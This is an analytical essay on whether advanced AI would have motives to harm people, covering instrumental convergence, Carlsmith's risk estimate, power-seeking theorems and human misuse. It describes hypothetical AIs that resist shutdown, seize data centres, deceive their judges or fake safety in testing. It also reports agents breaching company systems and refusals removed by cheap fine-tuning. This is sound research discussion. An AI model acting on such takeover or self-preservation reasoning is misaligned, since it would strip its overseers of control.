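Defenders of the argument about motives often add claims about what machines can do, and some of these claims are now out of date. In 2018 Pinker wrote in Popular Science that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual work). He thought such a project commercially dubious and the idea barely coherent. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that early forms of superintelligence could arrive within a few years. LeCun doubted the date, but companies were by then clearly trying to build such systems.

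Pinker also wrote that without human cooperation an AGI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who said that an AI with a design for a better chip would still need factories, energy and materials from around the world. But developers now connect AI models to the internet and let them run other software, so Pinker's description no longer fits them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so without that company's cooperation. Pinker had noted that no program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab. The same agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, though that is still far from a takeover.

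In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI needs humans to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. They expected full automation of the economy to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene. This is a reason to expect warning, but it offers only limited reassurance about an AI's motives. An AI that protected people because it needed electricity would already be acting to keep itself running, and it would lose that reason to protect them once machines could run the power stations.

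In 2015 Pinker thought that a human villain was also unlikely to succeed. Such a person would need technical brilliance and a large team of competent, loyal and secretive accomplices, and the plot would have to survive detection, betrayal and bad luck. AI may remove some of these requirements. Swoboda and colleagues describe how language models could give small groups or individuals the expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens that they lack.

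Pinker's failed predictions don't refute his argument about motives. In the risk formula, the predictions concern whether a system could do harm and whether anyone could stop it, while the argument concerns whether it would use its power harmfully. If ability doesn't imply desire, that holds however powerful the machine is. But if Pinker is wrong about motives, a machine would be fairly safe only if it were weak.

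Pinker is also the first listed signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026, just before shares in the AI company Anthropic were due to start trading. An introduction to it says that Anthropic and its rivals are "racing to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. It says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to oppose what it calls a "reckless attempt to amass power", which it says the company justifies by appealing to the greater good.

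Pinker's signature doesn't show that he has changed his mind about AI's motives. The statement attributes the warning about escape to Anthropic, and its own complaint is about the conduct of a company run by people. Its signatories range from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks, whose organisation arranged the statement, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Earlier in 2026, Boudry was still citing Pinker for the view that "superintelligence" is an incoherent term.

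### Harm without a wish to dominate

Critics reply that the worry does not depend on an AI wanting to rule. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes a comparison Yudkowsky made in an interview: people who build a skyscraper over an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. The ants die as a side effect of an ordinary goal, so evidence that builders have no urge to dominate ants would not make the ants any safer.

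The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection when LeCun shared his 2019 article online. Russell described a version of the coffee robot in which a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Pressing the button is part of the robot's best plan, however small the chance that the human will interfere. Russell gave the robot no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

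Zador answered that attacking humans would rarely be the best plan in reality, because they might retaliate. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural choice.

LeCun answered differently. He agreed that a badly designed robot could behave this way, but said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Cars without brakes would kill people too, so manufacturers fit brakes. If something still went wrong, engineers could change the objective or use other AIs to stop the machine.

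Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and cited one of LeCun's own examples. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said it stopped because that was the wrong objective, and that the system was already reaching billions of people by then. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that companies can correct their mistakes. He expected more mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but not an accidental threat to humanity's existence.

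By this point the two men were arguing about how reliably engineers would build in safeguards, and no longer about whether a machine needs a survival instinct to be dangerous. LeCun had conceded that it doesn't when he made the comparison with brakes, since a car has no wish to hit anyone. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun's case therefore depends on a prediction about human competence as well as on the absence of an evolved drive.

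### Understanding an instruction and being moved by it

Pinker thinks the newer fear contradicts itself. In the stories he has in mind, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. These stories, he wrote in Popular Science, assume that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would foolishly put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also assume that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains wouldn't understand what people meant. He argues that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out a speaker's intentions, such as understanding that "Kill the light" means to turn it off.

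Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, adds that advanced societies have become obsessed with safety. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He sees no reason why engineers would abandon this concern for safety when they build AI.

This is a good answer to stories about a literal-minded genie. A machine that shot the light would show a lack of intelligence, and a more intelligent one would make fewer such mistakes.

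But a person can understand what someone wants without wanting it too. A con man uses his understanding of his victim's wishes to get the victim's money. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was meant to achieve and still help clients avoid it. Similarly, an AI could know that its operators didn't want the town flooded and flood it anyway if its goal depended only on the water level.

Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence implies that intelligence can't supply the goal of doing what people mean, any more than it can supply the goal of ruling them. Richard Loosemore's argument that an AI would correct its own faulty design also assumes that the AI already has the goal of doing what people mean. The ability to balance conflicting goals doesn't supply it either. An agent balances only the goals it has, and someone still has to make human safety one of them.

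An AI's goal may also come from rewards rather than instructions. Developers train many systems by rewarding some behaviour, and a reward has no meaning for the system to interpret. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned what its training rewarded, not because it had misread an instruction. A cleverer agent with the same tendency might also have run past the coin and reached the end sooner.

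Pinker's conclusion could still be right for another reason. Developers can reward a language model for doing what users meant, so that it learns both to understand their intentions and to act on them. If this works reliably, a system clever enough to be dangerous would usually also be willing to do what people intended. But that willingness would come from its training, not its intelligence, so developers would have to test for it separately. A clever system that was only pretending to be willing might pass those tests.

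## The view that ordinary goals supply the reason

Super-Gandhi is safe because he has no reason to hurt anyone. Many of the people who worry most about AI accept this, but they think a powerful AI probably would have a reason. Almost any goal could provide one, if the AI could achieve it better with more power and nobody in its way.

This claim is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, getting resources and information, becoming better at thinking, and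 keeping options open. Most of these are either forms of power (the ability to influence what happens) or ways of getting it.

### A machine that proves theorems

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help, because the AI could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Staying switched on would help too, since it can't prove anything once it is switched off. It would also benefit if its owners couldn't interfere, since they could switch it off, take away its computers or give it a different goal.

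Whether the AI would act on any of this depends on the details of its goal. Suppose it proves 100 theorems a year and its owners plan to replace it in two years. It could instead try to take over a data centre and make itself impossible to switch off. The attempt has a 5% chance of success, in which case the AI would prove 1,000 theorems a year for 50 years. If the attempt fails, the owners switch the AI off at once.

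| The AI's goal | Result if it cooperates | Average result if it attempts a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Prove as many theorems as possible, with no time limit | 200 theorems | 5% of 50,000, or 2,500 theorems |
| Prove as many theorems as possible this week | About 2 theorems | 5% of about 19, or 1 theorem |
| Prove one particular theorem, which it has a 99% chance of proving anyway | 99% chance | At most a 5% chance |
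| Prove as many theorems as possible, but count a takeover as badly as losing a million theorems | 200 theorems | 2,500 minus 50,000, or a loss of 47,500 theorems |

Only the first goal favours the takeover. It is long-term, open-ended (no number of theorems is ever enough), and indifferent to side effects. Each of the other goals lacks one of these features, and an AI pursuing it does better by cooperating.

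But the third goal would stop being safe if the AI became powerful enough. If a takeover were 99.9% certain to succeed, and the extra computers made the proof almost certain, the AI would have a better chance of proving its one theorem by taking over than by cooperating. Its greater capability would have made it more inclined to attempt a takeover, even though its goal hadn't changed.

Matthew Graves, then a staff writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this problem in Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017) with an AI that has to put a single strawberry on a plate and then stop. If it always maximises its chance of success, it can keep finding ways to raise that chance slightly, such as seizing the world's computers to simulate ways it might be wrong about the strawberry. Designers could penalise plans with a large impact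 on the world, but "impact" is very hard to define. They could tell the AI to settle for a good enough plan, but building a second AI that does maximise might count as one.

Graves's problem arises only for a machine that pursues the last fraction of a percent in its chance of success. A machine that stopped once it had put the strawberry down wouldn't need the world's computers.

### Indifference is enough

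Nate Soares, the president of the same institute, argued in 2023, for two reasons, that complete indifference to people would be enough to lead an AI to kill them.

Soares's first reason is that living things contain energy that an AI could use. Space contains far more, but the AI could use both. Harvesting the Earth's living things would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more energy than it used. The AI might also kill everyone without harvesting them, for instance by surrounding the sun with machines to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. The second reason is that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival to the first.

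One objection is that humans are far more powerful than cows and haven't wiped them out. Soares replied that people can't yet take a cow apart and make something more useful to them than a cow. Horses lost most of their economic use after the car was invented, and their numbers fell dramatically. He thinks the remaining horses are around because some people like them.

In 2015, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published a mathematical version of the argument, which Thorstad (2024) examines in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Their model divides an imaginary universe into regions and gives an agent resources that it can move between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take that region's resources whenever this lets it do better elsewhere, unless it has an even better plan for using the region. If it does care, but the difference between the region's best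 and worst states is worth at most *c* to it, it will still take resources from the region when the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

Thorstad finds the result about indifference plausible but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The claim that an AI would care so little about people is what needs an argument. In the model, someone has to set the value of each region from outside, and a designer could give a high value to the region where humans live. The agent would then have reason to bring resources into that region.

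Soares agrees that his argument has this gap. He said several times in the discussion that the argument doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to people, and that it also needs the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about them at all. He defends that claim elsewhere.

Some of his critics thought that even a tiny amount of concern might save people, because sparing them would take so few of a superintelligence's resources. Only about one two-billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI that valued humanity at more than that share of the sun's output would have reason to leave the Earth its sunlight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at closer to 50% than 99%. Soares thought it fairly implausible that an AI would care about people even this much. One of the critics called it "totally insane" to rely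 on an AI's slight kindness, and they weren't arguing that a takeover would be acceptable if people survived it.

### Ability first, then aim

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the case in two steps. He first argued that advanced AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something directed them to, for whatever reason. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a later essay on his blog Cold Takes, he considered whether anything would. Pinker's remark that an AGI would be a brain in a vat challenges the first step, and his argument that a designed mind could resemble a shmoo challenges the second.

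Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean only what a chess program does when it picks moves that lead towards checkmate. He imagines an assistant with a web browser and some access to its user's bank account. The user asks it to buy a great TV for a great price. Its possible moves include haggling with sellers, deceiving them, and exploiting security holes in their websites. It could choose any of these without malice, simply because it calculates that the move will help to get the TV.

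If a company's AI assistant sent deceptive emails to get cheap televisions, Karnofsky expects that the company would notice and stop it. He worries about the behaviour that the company doesn't notice. Suppose a human judge marks an AI's answers and is sometimes wrong. An AI that says whatever the judge will believe gets better marks than one that tells the truth, so the marking favours deception. Systems trained this way could end up with aims that nobody intended, and control of the world would be useful for achieving almost any of those aims.

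He thinks disaster is likely if developers build powerful enough systems with methods like today's and take no specific measures against these problems. He assumed there would be no such measures to simplify the analysis, and he planned to relax that assumption in later essays. Developers do take such measures, so his conclusion shows why they are needed but isn't a forecast by itself.

### Danger without wants

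*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, describes how a language model could be dangerous even though, as Boudry observes, it sits idle until somebody asks it something. Boudry's observation therefore may not answer Karnofsky.

The model in the story only predicts text. It has no wants and no memory, and it can't think coherently for more than about ten seconds at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short computer program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

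The model has no plan to gain power. It produces the program because trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips, and its training made it good at answering questions. But the program does have a goal, and it can use the model's intelligence any number of times to pursue that goal. The user decides not to run it. The essay suggests that if the user had, the program might have crashed or placed many unwanted orders. Or some copy of the model might have detected that the effort was badly coordinated and repeatedly improved the program until it became a powerful agent devoted to paperclips.

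The first part of this story has since become ordinary practice, but the runaway ending is much more speculative. Each improvement has to work, and a model that thinks in ten-second bursts might never get that far. The essay also asserts that all models will eventually kill people through agents, which goes well beyond the story.

Still, the example is a good reason not to judge a system's safety only by whether the model at its centre wants anything. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the model might not intend to acquire anything even though the larger system built around it does.

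### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divides the case for worry into steps and estimates the probability of each. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems he considers also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

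All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | The motives of humans |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | The motives of AI |
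| 4. Some systems in use seek power in such ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The motives of AI, with enough capability to do the damage |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Capability, and whether people can stop it |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | Neither; a judgement of value |

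The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He bases the first premise on his forecast of technical progress. He gives the second a high probability because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for so many tasks, though he allows that collections of specialised tools might perform them instead.

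He doubts the third premise most. Developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and he calls pretending to be safe "a fairly specific behavior" that only some systems would have a reason for. But he also expects companies to misjudge how well they can control a profitable system, and some to take the risk knowingly.

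He thinks the fourth premise could fail because smaller accidents would come first and people would respond to them. The fifth could fail because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

The third and fourth premises contain most of the answer to the question about super-Gandhi. Their probabilities multiply to 26%, Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that dangerous motives would arise and do great damage if such systems were feasible and people had strong incentives to build them. Someone convinced by Pinker's argument about motives would put this figure much lower. If the first two premises are now treated as practically certain, Carlsmith's original numbers for the other premises give an overall risk of about 10%.

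He warns readers not to take these numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Are long chains improbable?

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that every AI doomsday story depends on a long sequence of ifs, and that the doom doesn't happen if any one of them fails. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug.

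Shermer is right that a chain of events can't be more probable than its least probable step. But the number of steps alone doesn't determine the chain's probability. Five steps with a 50% chance each give about 3%, and five with a 90% chance each give 59%. Shermer doesn't estimate the probability of each step in his column. He does say that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks, but progress since 2017 has made that much less reassuring.

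Graves answered a companion piece by Shermer, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, in the same issue of *Skeptic*. He accepted the rule about chains, but said his claims were about outcomes rather than particular ways of reaching them. Researchers might reach human-level AI through better algorithms, faster hardware or studies of the brain, and if one approach failed they could try another. Likewise, an AI could end up with any of a great many wrong goals, and most of them would bring it into competition with people for resources.

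Winfield's own chain supports Graves here. Two of its five steps are about an AI that understands and improves itself, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on either. A proof that self-improvement is impossible would therefore break Winfield's chain without affecting Carlsmith's argument.

The arithmetic can also support Graves's reply. If five independent paths each had a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But the paths to an AI catastrophe aren't independent. If all of them require an AI that would use its power harmfully, and the chance of that is 2%, then even fifty paths can't raise the total above 2%. Graves's reply therefore works better for the claim that powerful AI will arrive, where his paths are alternatives, than for the claim that it will have dangerous motives.

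Carlsmith warns that multiplying the premises' probabilities can give too low an answer. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for which he would add a percentage point or two. Using fewer premises doesn't solve the problem, because a single broad premise can hide several conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this isn't much of a test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

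### "Power would help" and "it will pursue power"

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the usual case for instrumental convergence runs together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three of them:

- **Power would help.** It would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- **The agent will pursue power.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to try to get it.
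- **The agent will pursue power to the point of catastrophe.** They are likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the third claim, and most of the familiar examples support only the first. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly any try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

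Thorstad's scruples have the same effect as the million-theorem penalty in the last row of the theorem-prover's table. An agent with these scruples can know exactly how useful a takeover would be and still reject it.

In response to the objection that a misaligned AI would have no scruples about people losing control, Thorstad argues that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't conquer the world to make them drink more. To be dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that enough of it could outweigh that loss. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but the known examples, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, are far less extreme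 and often involve very simple systems.

Thorstad also tried an example of Stuart Russell's, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that a modern AI would understand the instruction, but a system whose only goal was to cure cancer could have produced the same answer.

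Thorstad's distinction weakens confident predictions of doom more than it weakens an estimate like Carlsmith's. He argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, but he doesn't show that they are unlikely to. Carlsmith gave his two premises about AI motives a combined probability of 26%, so he didn't assume that an AI will pursue power whenever power would help it. A reader persuaded by Thorstad should lower that figure, but would need another argument to bring it close to zero.

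### What the proofs establish

Several researchers have tried to settle the matter mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. It can shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or move on to states where it has more choices. They proved that, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the possible ways to arrange them among the states favour the option with more choices as favour the one with fewer. In a simplified case with one shutdown state and three others that the agent could stay in, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements.

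Thorstad objects that shuffling values tells us little about a real agent. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these four acts would rank a crime highest, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him his values at random. He also suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, the same theorem would imply that most shuffles favour going there. Either adding harmless states is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

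The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also started from random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that if such an agent were instrumentally rational (good at choosing means to its ends), it would tend to preserve its desires, as Gandhi does when he refuses the murder pill, and to favour choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad gives a third bias, towards preserving options. None of the three is a bias towards taking over, and Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even close off options, since it could leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

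Tarsney replied to both critics in June 2025. He thought there was "something importantly right" about the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and he tried to state it precisely. In his model, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that leads to a finite set of at least three outcomes. The agent always maximises its expected utility and is certain that its goals won't change. Its utilities are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences is ruled out, except that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

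An option gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about by choosing that option. One option gives more power than another if its set is larger, and Tarsney considers three meanings of "larger":

- **The larger set contains everything in the smaller one and something more.** The agent is more likely to choose the option with more power, but not certain to. For example, one restaurant serves soup or fish, and another serves soup, fish or steak. If steak is the agent's favourite, which happens a third of the time, it picks the second restaurant. Otherwise it doesn't care and might as well toss a coin. It therefore picks the second restaurant two times in three.
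- **The larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.** The agent is almost certain to choose the option with more power. This would be the case if extra money raised its maximum chance of getting any outcome it liked from 80% to 90%.
- **The larger set would contain the smaller one if some outcomes swapped places.** The agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power, but not always more likely.

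Survival usually gives an agent more power in at least the first of these senses, because a working agent can remain inactive, as a destroyed one must, but can also act. Tarsney also shows that when the second sense applies, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the extra power.

These results partly justify the step from "would help" to "will pursue", but only for an agent that maximises a single utility function. They also don't answer Thorstad's bank example. Robbing a bank replaces a future in which a person is honest with one in which they have stolen, rather than simply adding to their options, and someone who cares about the difference may prefer to stay poor. Tarsney admits that most choices involve trade-offs of this kind, so real options will rarely if ever fit the first two patterns exactly. He proves that no measure of power that works for random goals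 can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the theory makes no prediction. He also says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because training undesirable tendencies out of AI systems may turn out to be fairly easy.

Other critics question whether means-end reasoning supports Bostrom's conclusions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove goal preservation from his list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support its conclusions about danger.

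Bales and colleagues raise a difficulty for both sides. Gallow's results depend on treating an AI's desires as a random sample of all possible desires, but real desires would come from a particular design and particular training. Tarsney's random agent has the same limitation. A proof about random goals would exaggerate the danger if training usually produced concern for people, and understate it if training usually produced open-ended ambition.

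Tarsney identifies one case in which instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour: when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent choosing between a little more money and a little more information might go either way, depending on its goal. But complete control would let it bring about whatever it liked best, so few goals would be better served by having less power. Similarly, the theorem-prover with only one theorem to prove had a use for a takeover that was almost certain to succeed, though not for one that would probably fail.

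## The view that power is reason enough

The arguments about motives leave a lot of doubt. Pinker can't show that a powerful AI would be harmless, and Carlsmith warned readers not to take his estimate of the danger too seriously. Some people think this doubt is a reason for precautions. They see no sense in waiting for proof that a system has a motive if it could kill a great many people and nobody knows what it would do.

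Three separate arguments support this view. The first is that intentions are hidden and can change, so it is safer to prepare for what others can do. The second is that an AI needs no harmful motive of its own, because people will supply one. The third is that a shift in power can give two sides a reason to fight even if neither hates the other. Each argument still depends on an assumption about what somebody wants, but none requires an AI that wishes people harm.

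### Planning for what others can do

Military planners have the same difficulty with foreign governments. They can count a neighbour's tanks in satellite photographs, but the photographs don't show what its leaders intend. Leaders may lie about their plans, and they can change their minds or lose office within weeks, while an army takes years to build. A cautious planner therefore prepares for what the neighbour could do.

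In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer combined the two considerations in a formula that defence analysts still use:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to a paper by Singer on disarmament. The formula implies that a country can stop looking threatening either by giving up its weapons or by losing the intent to use them.

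The multiplication helps explain why planners worry so much about powerful countries. Suppose a friendly country has 100 missiles and an estimated intent of 0.01, and a hostile one has 2 missiles and an estimated intent of 0.5. The estimated threat from each is 1. If the planner has underestimated each country's intent by 0.05, the true threat is 6 from the friendly country and 1.1 from the hostile one. The same mistake about intent matters fifty times as much for the country with more missiles, so it makes sense to keep a larger margin of safety against it.

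But the formula doesn't justify ignoring intent. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the Soviet Union's collapse removed the intent, even though the capability remained. She puts the threat after that at zero, which is too low, since Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads and many Western governments treated it as their main military threat again after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A planner in the 1990s would have regretted scrapping every defence, but would have wasted a fortune by continuing to prepare for a Soviet invasion.

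According to the theory of the balance of power, states form alliances against whichever state is strongest. Stephen Walt, another political scientist, examined the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) and concluded that states instead ally against the most threatening state. The threat a state poses depends on its overall power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem.

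According to Walt, the United States produced about 40% of the world's output in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5%. Most of Western Europe sided with the Americans against the Soviet Union, but governments that simply opposed the strongest state would have joined Stalin. Walt also reports that before the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. In his view, the allies united against the weaker side because Germany's aggression made it more dangerous.

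The planner's rule also depends on power being easier to measure than intent. That is often true of tanks. But Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, notes that estimates of national power are always approximations and that no single measure works for every state. The assumption may be less true of AI, whose abilities have sometimes surprised its builders.

The claim that intentions change applies well to AI. A government usually changes character only through an election or a coup, but a developer can retrain a model in days. Evidence that the current version is benign may not hold for the next one, or for a copy that somebody else has altered.

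### People supply the intent

An AI's own character matters less if anyone can use its power. The scientist Michael Nielsen made this argument in a talk in April 2025. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks the debate has focused too much on whether such systems would escape human control. "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred," he writes. That focus leads people who find a machine rebellion implausible to dismiss the whole danger, which he considers a mistake. He argues that the danger doesn't depend on whether AI stays under control, and he doesn't predict that it will.

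Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to help cause a pandemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample to the reply that nobody really wants the world to end. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause the apocalypse they had been predicting. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

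Pinker doubted that a villain could assemble enough skilled, loyal and secretive accomplices. Aum Shinrikyo did assemble them, but it fell far short of its aim because it lacked the competence. Nielsen fears that AI would supply that competence.

Another reply is that developers will train their systems to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen agrees that this has worked to some extent, but he doesn't expect it to last. Armies are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some open-source developers won't either. Refusals are also cheap to remove. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

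The number of users matters too. Suppose that one person in ten million would use such a system for mass murder, and that 100 million people have a version that does whatever they ask. On average, ten of them would use it that way, and the chance that at least one would is more than 99.99%. A system that refused to assist these people would reduce the danger, as long as they couldn't get another that complied. Making the system more obedient wouldn't, because it would obey them as well.

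But the other 99,999,990 people would have the same system, and most of them would want to stop an attack. The outcome depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. Nielsen relies on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could destroy humanity. Nobody knows of such a technology, but Nielsen argues that AI would speed up its discovery if it exists, and that nothing guarantees an equally cheap defence. If it doesn't exist, misuse of AI could still kill a great many people, but the argument that misuse could cause human extinction would be much weaker.

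Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people will deal with problems as they arise, using the police, laws and safety rules, with AI to help them. He agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions. But it takes time, and even experts can fail to see a sudden change coming. Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

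In a later postscript, Nielsen gives a good example in support of his critics. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better government helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume that it will improve quickly enough this time.

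Nielsen's most controversial conclusion is that much of the work on making AI obey its developers has probably increased the danger. For example, training with human feedback made ChatGPT politer and more useful, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He doesn't compare the risk this work removes with the risk it adds by speeding up AI development, and his conclusion depends on that comparison.

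The main argument doesn't depend on that conclusion. It starts from the premise that people may deliberately use AI to cause harm, which many sceptics already accept. Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and Caplan thought it plausible that governments would build dangerous AIs on purpose. So even if a motive is needed before AI is worth worrying about, the people who use it will have plenty.

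### A shift in power as a reason to fight

Scholars of war used to look for motives too. In an interview with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, one scholar said the traditional theory was that wars happen because somebody wants something, as Hitler wanted territory in Eastern Europe. Scholars now tend to see war as a failure of bargaining. The two sides still need something to disagree about, but most disputes end without violence because fighting is so destructive.

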